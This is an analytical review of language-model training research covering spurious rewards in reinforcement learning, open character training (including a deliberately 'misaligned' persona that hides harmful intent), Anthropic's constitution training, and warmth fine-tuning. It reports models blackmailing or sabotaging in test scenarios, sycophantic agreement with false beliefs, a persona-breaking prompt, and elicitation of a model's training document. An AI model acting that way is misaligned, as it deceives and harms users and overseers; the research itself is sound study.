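Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes the token down and only pushes it up if its probability falls below 0.68. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore keep rising while unlikely ones are held back, which reinforces the model's existing behavior.

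When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, but results varied widely between runs, and some unclipped runs reached high scores by chance. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation.

### Reasoning in code

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its replies and then made up the program's output, since it couldn't run code. These replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for replies in words alone. Random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to 95.6%.

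By step 150 of the random-reward run, the model had switched from words to code on 142 of the 500 test problems. It solved 34 of those 142 before training and 98 at step 150. This gain of 64 accounts for most of the net gain of 78 across the whole test. On the 268 problems where it used code both before training and at step 150, it solved slightly fewer than before.

To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made models begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training:

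| Model | Replies with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall score | Score with Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, but only 28.0% fits its overall score.

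These differences suggest why Llama and OLMo models generally did not gain from random or incorrect rewards. The Llama models and the base OLMo 2 wrote no code, so the rewards had no coding habit to strengthen. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 wrote code nearly all the time, but the code made it less accurate. A format reward alone made this model worse, but its score rose by 8.9 points when Shao and colleagues rewarded only well-formatted replies without Python.

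Writing code does not fully explain the gains, even for Qwen. The incorrect reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score just as much when replies containing Python could not earn it. Shao and colleagues think the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

The correct reward produced the highest score and reduced the use of code. The rewards therefore led to similar scores but different outputs.

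### Had Qwen seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, which is that random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers from its pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed no problems exactly. It had almost certainly seen many MATH-500 problems during pre-training.

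Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Comparing two years of AIME, an annual American mathematics competition, comes closer. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and incorrect rewards each raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. The 2025 problems were written after the model's training data ended, and on those the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each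 year has only 30 problems, so the figures are noisy, but they fit the view that familiar problems inflate the gains.

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to the model getting used to the official chat template. Qwen's base models score much lower when this template surrounds the question. *Spurious Rewards* also describes the model as very sensitive to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task gave a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt.

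The memory and clipping explanations are compatible. A model already assigns high probability to the tokens of a memorised answer, and Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument to explain why random rewards would lead the model to produce such answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of memory inside the models. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time. In Qwen, copying at layers 18 to 20 restored much of the trained model's accuracy, but layer 21 restored far less. In Llama, copying at any layer restored very little.

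This is evidence that Qwen changed in a way Llama did not, but it doesn't prove that the change was recall. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model solved by switching to code would also meet that definition.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often improved the model with clipping turned off. Random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues say that both DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model's base show signs of having been trained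 on MATH-500.

They argue that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. If n of G replies are correct, random rewards cost the correct replies an average of

n × (G − n) / G

in credit. With 16 replies, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 0.9 when 15 are. But this loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given the correct replies. On average, then, random rewards still don't favour correct replies over wrong ones. The formula may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

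Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve models and sometimes made them worse. None of the explanations fits every result, and the gain may depend on the setup. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random or incorrect rewards as a control. Without that control, a researcher could credit a new reward with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

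### Counting what a model can solve at all

If random rewards only bring out what a model can already do, perhaps accurate rewards mostly do the same. To find out, researchers need to know what the base model can do, including rarely. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

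A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but cuts the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that Qwen and Llama models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Another trained model started nearly 30 points ahead on a hard competition test, but its base model still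 overtook it.

A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Guessing is almost impossible in programming tasks, where a solution must pass every test. Yue and colleagues also report that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's replies can add new ones.

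The tilted distribution agrees only in part. With a pass-or-fail reward, it changes a success rate of p to

p × exp(1/beta) / ( p × exp(1/beta) + 1 − p )

This is higher than p for every problem the base model solves only some of the time, so pass@k should rise at every k. The losses must therefore come from the training procedure, as some of RLVR's loss of variety does. For example, an update that helps with one problem can make a rare solution to another even rarer.

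### Old steps and new solutions

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment provides evidence to the contrary. After training with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher average reward than the best of its 16 replies to each problem had earned before training, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not. Sixteen tries is a low bar, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed many more to match their trained versions. Still, the result shows that a reward can do more than save a model a few attempts.

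Wu and colleagues think that Qwen learned to apply its skill at single steps to longer calculations. Small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole calculation. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 50-step calculation about once in 56 million tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Every step was already common in the base model, but sampling from it would almost never produce the full solution. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on whether one considers the individual steps or the whole solution.

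Such a model would almost never earn a reward if it trained only on 50-step problems, but it could improve on shorter problems first and then move on to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes this side of the argument, against the doubt expressed in the title of Yue and colleagues' paper.

The question remained open in mid-2026. Yue and colleagues restricted their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration and practice with multi-step tasks might overcome the limit. Also, a base model that fails a problem 1,000 times may still be able to solve it, but very rarely.

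## Training eleven personas into open models

Developers who want a model to sound relaxed or kind use character training, which is post-training aimed at a model's persona rather than its abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI do this, but neither had disclosed its full method by late 2025. Lambert complained in his newsletter, Interconnects, that there were no clean, public recipes for character training and no standard ways to evaluate it.

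In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first open recipe for character training. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the personas, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, are mainly about manner. Three have more to do with values. The flourishing persona puts humanity's good first, the loving one cares for all living beings, and the misaligned one hides harmful intentions behind helpful-sounding advice.

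### From ten sentences to preference pairs

Each persona starts from a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The ten statements in the nonchalant constitution describe a speaker who treats even serious topics lightly, avoids formal language, keeps answers short and enjoys simple pleasures.

The researchers wrote five prompts for every statement, and Llama 3.3 70B generated another 45, for a total of about 500 prompts per persona. In one of the nonchalant prompts, the user has just sent an embarrassing typo to their boss. The researchers added general prompts from an existing dataset called LIMA, then made preference pairs in three steps:

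1. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers in character, and its answer becomes the preferred reply.
2. The model they want to train, the student, answers the same prompt without the constitution. Its answer becomes the rejected reply.
3. DPO trains the student on these pairs, with the constitution left out.

Nobody compares the two replies, because the teacher's always wins. We can work out what reward this implies. Let c(y) be the probability that the teacher gives reply y, and p(y) the probability that the untrained student does. If a pair contains replies a and b, the chance that a came from the teacher is

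c(a) p(b) / ( c(a) p(b) + c(b) p(a) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log( c(y) / p(y) ). The best possible model under DPO is therefore

t(y) = p(y) × ( c(y) / p(y) )^(1/beta) / Z

At a beta of 1, this is the teacher's distribution. Maiya and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, which raises the ratio between teacher and student to the tenth power. Suppose the student is the poem model, which gives blunt, balanced and gushing replies with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The optimal student then gives a balanced reply more than 99.9% of the time, so in theory a student can become a more extreme version of its teacher. The loss has two additions that work against this, a further KL penalty and a term that rewards the student for imitating the preferred replies.

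The implied reward also covers every difference between teacher and student, including those unrelated to the persona. The paper prints one exchange for each persona. In seven of the eleven, the original Llama's reply contains a numbered list, and none of those seven has a list after DPO. The loving constitution, for example, doesn't mention lists or length. Prose may suit a loving reply better, or the student may have learned GLM's usual style along with the persona, but one example per persona isn't enough to tell which.

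### Diaries, biographies and conversations with a copy

In the next stage, the student writes about itself, responding 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, including requests for a diary entry, a letter to an earlier version of itself and a Wikipedia-style biography. Two copies of the model also hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns each. In half of these they can discuss any subject, and in the rest they are invited to reflect on themselves. Training ends with SFT on all 12,000 texts.

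The nonchalant Llama wrote a biography of itself in which "Llama" stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and the model has eight guiding principles, including always staying chill. Maiya and colleagues hope that the model learns finer details of its character from such texts than the constitution contains. But the model wrote them with the constitution in its system prompt, which the researchers removed only before training. The eight principles are therefore probably a paraphrase of the ten statements in the prompt, and we can't treat them as evidence of what the model had learned from DPO. This stage is another form of context distillation, with diaries and biographies in place of ordinary answers.

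The conversations varied much more in wording than the self-reflections, and this variety reduced the loss of quality that can come from training a model on its own output. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow.

Each stage of training changed how the nonchalant Llama answered a user who asked if it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. The original model gave a six-point list that covered noise rules, animal control and keeping a record of the barking. After DPO, the model gave much of the same advice in three chatty paragraphs and suggested a cup of tea. The finished model wrote a single paragraph that suggested a chat through the fence or enjoying "the free alarm system", and ended with "Just roll with it!"

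Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content. Here the content changed too, since the finished reply no longer mentions noise rules or animal control. The sycophantic persona changed the content more seriously. When a user planned an essay arguing that all music since the 20th century is bad, the original Llama listed counterarguments, but the trained version praised the idea and offered none.

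### Which traits a model chooses

Models' descriptions of their own personalities often match their behaviour poorly, so Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. For each test, they randomly picked two traits from a list of 144 single words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and used the system prompt to instruct the model to choose one and express it without revealing which. The model then replied to a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen.

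From 25,000 such judgements, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess organisations do for players:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^( (E(b) − E(a)) / 400 ) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Each trait appeared in about 350 tests.

Before training, the three models favored different traits. Qwen tended to choose "methodical" and "formal", Llama more often chose "colloquial", and Gemma's highest-scoring trait was "anxious". Training on the loving constitution raised the average Spearman correlation between the models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The scores also spread out, so the models' preferences became stronger as well as more similar.

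Three different starting points led to similar results, which is good evidence that the training data largely determined which traits the models favoured. But the models shared a teacher as well as a constitution, so they may have converged partly on GLM's style. The wider spread of scores may also explain some of the rise, because random errors change a ranking less when the scores are further apart.

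The test could also distinguish similar personas. In Llama, the flourishing and loving constitutions both lowered the ranking of traits such as arrogance, but flourishing shifted the model toward ethics and away from sycophancy, while loving made it gentler and more contemplative. Maiya and colleagues take the decline of opposing traits as a sign that the models learned the intent of a constitution and not just its wording. However, Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise, and only which traits fall is informative.

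### Prompting, steering and training compared

A developer could also create a persona by leaving the constitution in the system prompt, or by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes. In a lecture, Lambert ranks prompting, steering and training in increasing order of effect and effort, and says prompting gets "shockingly far" but isn't stable.

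To test how stable the personas were, Maiya and colleagues collected replies to 500 prompts, then tried to break the persona by adding an instruction such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. Prompted personas often reverted to the usual assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

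This persistence isn't always desirable. One of the eight added instructions is a polite request for a "neutral, natural tone and style". A user who asks for that presumably wants it, and the prompted model is the one that complies.

In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The first answer pulls the model back toward its old persona. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores for this test, where 1 is perfect and guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. It also gives the share of comparisons in which GLM 4.5 Air found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those of each alternative, averaged over personas:

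| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-turn score, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second-turn score, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second-turn gains look large, but introspection may not have caused them. The DPO data contained only single replies, while the self-conversations ran for ten turns, so the later stage was the first to train the model to stay in character through a conversation. It also added about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million used for DPO. A fair control would replace those 8 million tokens with the same amount of ordinary conversation in character. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the introspective data work and suggest varying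 the amount and source of the data.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that trained models are more coherent than prompted ones for all three models, but Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, which is consistent with a tie. They suggest that Gemma exaggerates less than the others when prompted. If so, the advantage of training depends on how well a model can already play a persona from a prompt, and it might shrink in larger models.

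GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred replies for training and then judged the trained models, so it may have favored replies that resembled its own writing. The steering baseline was probably weaker than it could have been, too. The researchers set its strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, and some steered replies broke down into capital letters and long runs of hyphenated words. Newer methods rely less on trial and error. *Persona Dosing* (2026), for example, trains a controller for graded steering on 150 in-character replies per trait.

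### Effects on benchmark scores

Maiya and colleagues tested the flourishing, loving and misaligned models on five standard benchmarks and reported that character training does not degrade a model's capabilities. According to them, the only notable reductions came from the misaligned persona. Their scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, don't support this for Qwen:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
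|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points with both benign personas, more than four times the standard error of the difference. That is awkward for the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell people hard truths. The flourishing Llama also scored lower than the original on all five benchmarks, though most of those drops could be due to chance.

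Other scores went up. The flourishing Qwen rose from 59.5% to 70.2% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Training a persona is unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense. The benchmarks measure the probability a model assigns to each of a fixed set of answers, and a change of style can shift those probabilities without a change in knowledge. Some of the loss on TruthfulQA may therefore also come from a change of style.

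The misaligned models' drops in score are easier to explain, because their constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice and their training data contained subtly wrong answers. Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. The researchers did not run the benchmarks on the other eight personas, including the nonchalant and impulsive ones, so those personas' effect on scores is unknown.

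### Other researchers' tests

Other researchers have since tested the released models with different judges. In *EigenBench* (2025), a group of models judge one another's replies against a constitution. The researchers tested the original Llama, the loving Llama and a Llama with the loving constitution in its prompt, and took the results as confirmation that the training works.

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, extends this to all 11 Qwen personas and scores each against all 11 constitutions. It also adds Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the judges. Training on a constitution raised a model's score on it by an average of 156 Elo points. The flourishing persona gained only 15, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless. All the other personas, even the loving one, scored lower on the flourishing constitution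 than the original Qwen.

The strangest result is that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the misaligned model. The sarcastic constitution calls for mockery and backhanded compliments but not for harm. When the researchers put the same constitution in Qwen's prompt instead, the judges found the model's sarcasm theatrical and did not score it as misaligned. The same text can therefore lead to different outputs depending on whether a developer uses it as a prompt or as a source of training pairs. The judges saw only replies to moral dilemmas, where sarcasm may look worse than it would in small talk.

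The preprint also qualifies the finding that trained personas resist prompts. The researchers gave the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models each of the three constitutions as prompts. On the loving constitution, training explained 95.2% of the variation in scores. On the misaligned one, the prompt explained 57.4%, more than training did. A loving prompt also undid most of the misaligned model's character. A persona that agrees with a model's earlier training seems harder to override with a prompt.

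Personas also weaken outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of ten of the released personas as agents that use tools and send emails. The classifier's F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails. With DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26, so introspection helped there too. But the classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may have missed personas that a human reader would notice in an email. A commenter noted that the models might also suppress their character in emails written during an ordinary chat. The post presents its chat scores as a reproduction of the original results, but it compares first replies with the original paper's second-turn scores.

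*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how a persona spreads from the topics in its training data to other topics. In five instruction-tuned models, plotting how often personas appeared on the training topics against how often they appeared on other topics often gave a straight line, once both rates were converted to probits (positions on a normal curve). As an invented example, if every probit dropped by 1, a persona that appeared in 84% of replies on the training topics would appear in 50% on other topics, and one that appeared in 98% would appear in 85%. For unsafe personas, the line was steeper when training changed only the model's early layers than when it changed only later ones.

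Repeated training can strengthen a persona, depending on the method. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that a model's traits mostly persist or fade over repeated rounds of SFT on synthetic data. Repeated DPO can amplify them, unless each round restarts from the base model. This fits the goblin case, where the suspected loop needed a reward as well as reused outputs.

A developer's blog post, *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, reports substantial improvements from 47 training runs on five personas. Because it puts the introspective SFT first and DPO last, it is better evidence for the two methods than for their original order. *A list of research directions in character training* asks whether DPO is the best way to transfer a constitution, and whether self-reflections or self-conversations matter more.

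### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that lists the behaviour it wants. Its explanation of the goblins is one of the few public accounts of how it has trained a particular personality. The goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy system prompt by accident, whereas Maiya and colleagues remove a persona's prompt during training so that the persona will spread beyond it.

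More is public about Anthropic's method, partly because of a leak. In late 2025, Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed the document was part of Claude's training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* adds that this training included supervised training. Anthropic released the full text in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution*. It has more than 35,000 tokens, compared with ten sentences for the nonchalant persona.

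Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists several kinds of training data that Claude produces from the constitution, including documents about the constitution, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. The rankings could serve the same purpose as the preference pairs in the open recipe, but they are based on the replies' merits, whereas the pairs always favor the teacher's reply.

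*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these methods by how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action, such as blackmail or sabotage, in invented scenarios. SFT on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples using scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even worse, probably because that model was a poor judge of such situations. The researchers then generated examples with extra instructions in the system prompt and deleted the instructions before training. These examples more often explained the ethical reasons for an action, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

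A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude had rewritten each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and without that step the rate was 19%. These are a company's results on its own tests, but they suggest that a constitution's effect depends heavily on how developers turn it into examples.

Anthropic's results are also relevant to the introspective stage of the open recipe. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on the same material rewritten as chats. The documents taught the constitution's content better, perhaps because models learn facts mainly from documents, while chats about unfamiliar facts may teach them that assistants make things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about behaviour. Training on a mixture of such documents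 and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces a constitution of 35 articles even earlier, during pre-training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

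## Training five models to sound warm

Qwen's loving persona scored about seven points lower than the original model on TruthfulQA, although nobody had trained it to be less truthful. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this kind of side effect more directly by fine-tuning five models to sound friendlier and counting their mistakes. The study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first appeared as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

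### 3,667 friendlier replies

The training data came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and donated. The researchers sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, and sampled equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking. Its instructions, printed in full in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use informal language and an inclusive "we", reassure users, validate their feelings, and preserve all factual details.

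The researchers used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To track warmth, they had GPT-2 compute how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log p(text | close relationship) − log p(text | distant relationship)

The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

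The test questions came from four sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to ask about a relative. Some versions of each question added a remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. Some also added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. GPT-4o graded the models' answers. On a sample, it agreed with two human graders 90% and 86% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

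### How many more mistakes

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points, but errors rose by 11 points when users stated a false belief, 11.9 when they expressed sadness, and only 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. In one example, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

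These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which reports increases of 10 to 30 points without explaining the range. It most likely comes from a table in the preprint that breaks the results down by model and type of question. The increases in that table run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and about a third are above 10, so the abstract seems to describe the worse conditions rather than the typical one. The university's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), says "up to 30% less accurate", which doesn't distinguish percentage points from percentages. In the worst condition, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 points, or 36%.

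A few rows of that table show how much the models differ. The figures are increases in the error rate, in percentage points:

| | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
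| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the damage worse in Qwen and both Llama models, but on questions without a false belief it made the damage smaller in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The 11.9-point average hides this split. But every model got worse in every column, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one model.

The 11-point increase for false beliefs includes mistakes that the warm models would have made anyway. In the preprint's analysis, the error rate rose by 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 points with one, so only about 3.4 points represent extra agreement with the user.

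### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran standard tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K). Most scores hardly changed. The clear exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o also fell from 84.3% to 82.2%, a small drop but larger than the margins of error. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

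Reply length explains little of the difference in errors between the warm models and the originals. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and longer replies had slightly fewer errors. But adjusting for length lowers the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative control trained models to sound cold instead of warm. GPT-4o rewrote the replies in a direct, brief and unemotional style, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions.

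This control is stronger than it looks, because GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewrite had lost or distorted facts, the cold replies would have the same faults. Such faults were a risk because the researchers had checked only 50 of the 3,667 warm replies against the originals. If 2% of the rewrites were faulty, a sample of 50 would include none of them 36% of the time.

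Cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, so part of the gap between the warm and cold models comes from the cold model's improvement. A model trained on ChatGPT's unedited replies would be a better baseline.

Refusals complicate the comparison slightly because the researchers left them out of the scores on every task except Disinfo. Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before warmth training and 50 afterwards, and Llama 8B changed by a similar amount. If the original models refused the harder questions, the warm versions were scored on a harder set. This could account for at most about four points on one task in two models.

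Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training the models for it. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. In the preprint, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama 70B's by 4.4. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.3 points and Llama's barely changed. Llama's result suggests that a friendly manner doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

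### Warmth and agreement in the same texts

The models learned by imitating examples, without any reward. The examples were supposed to preserve the facts in ChatGPT's answers, but the models still became less accurate. SFT alone can therefore change a persona, including parts of it that nobody meant to change.

A simple explanation is that warm replies and agreeable replies tend to go together in the text that models learn from. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model divides its replies as follows:

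| | Agrees | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0.08 | 0.72 |

In this invented example, 40% of warm replies agree with the false claim, compared with 10% of neutral ones. Warm replies make up 20% of the total, so the model agrees 16% of the time overall. If training raises the share of warm replies to 90% without changing the proportions within each row, the model agrees 37% of the time, even though the training favored neither agreeing nor correcting.

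A reward for warmth would do the same, because replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities in the tilted distribution. In either case, when developers train for warmth, the starting model determines what else increases with it. This fits the earlier experiment in which a reward for supportiveness also increased inappropriate agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the link. It may be present in human conversations, since people often soften the truth to be kind. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference training. The study can't separate these explanations because all five models had been through post-training before the experiment. Running the same experiment on base models would help separate them.

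The training examples may also have taught agreement more directly. To find refusals, the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". That search would also catch replies in which ChatGPT apologised for a mistake after a user objected. One printed answer from the warm Mistral Small looks like an imitation of such a reply. When asked which leader of the Scottish National Party resigned in July 2000, the model apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for the correction and gave the wrong name, although the printed question contains no correction. Cold rewriting would probably have removed most of the apologies, so the cold models don't rule this explanation out.

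### Directions for traits

Correlations in text are only part of an explanation, because a model must represent them somehow. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these lists over replies that show a trait and over replies that show its opposite. The difference is a persona vector:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

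Activation steering with this vector makes the trait stronger:

new h = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the list of activations, μ is its typical length, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v, and c sets the strength of the push. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), which applied it to traits such as evil and sycophancy.

If the vectors for two traits point in similar directions, a change in one trait also changes the other. For example, if the vectors for warmth and sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations 10 units toward warmth would also move them 3 units toward sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure their models' activations, so this is only a possible explanation for their result.

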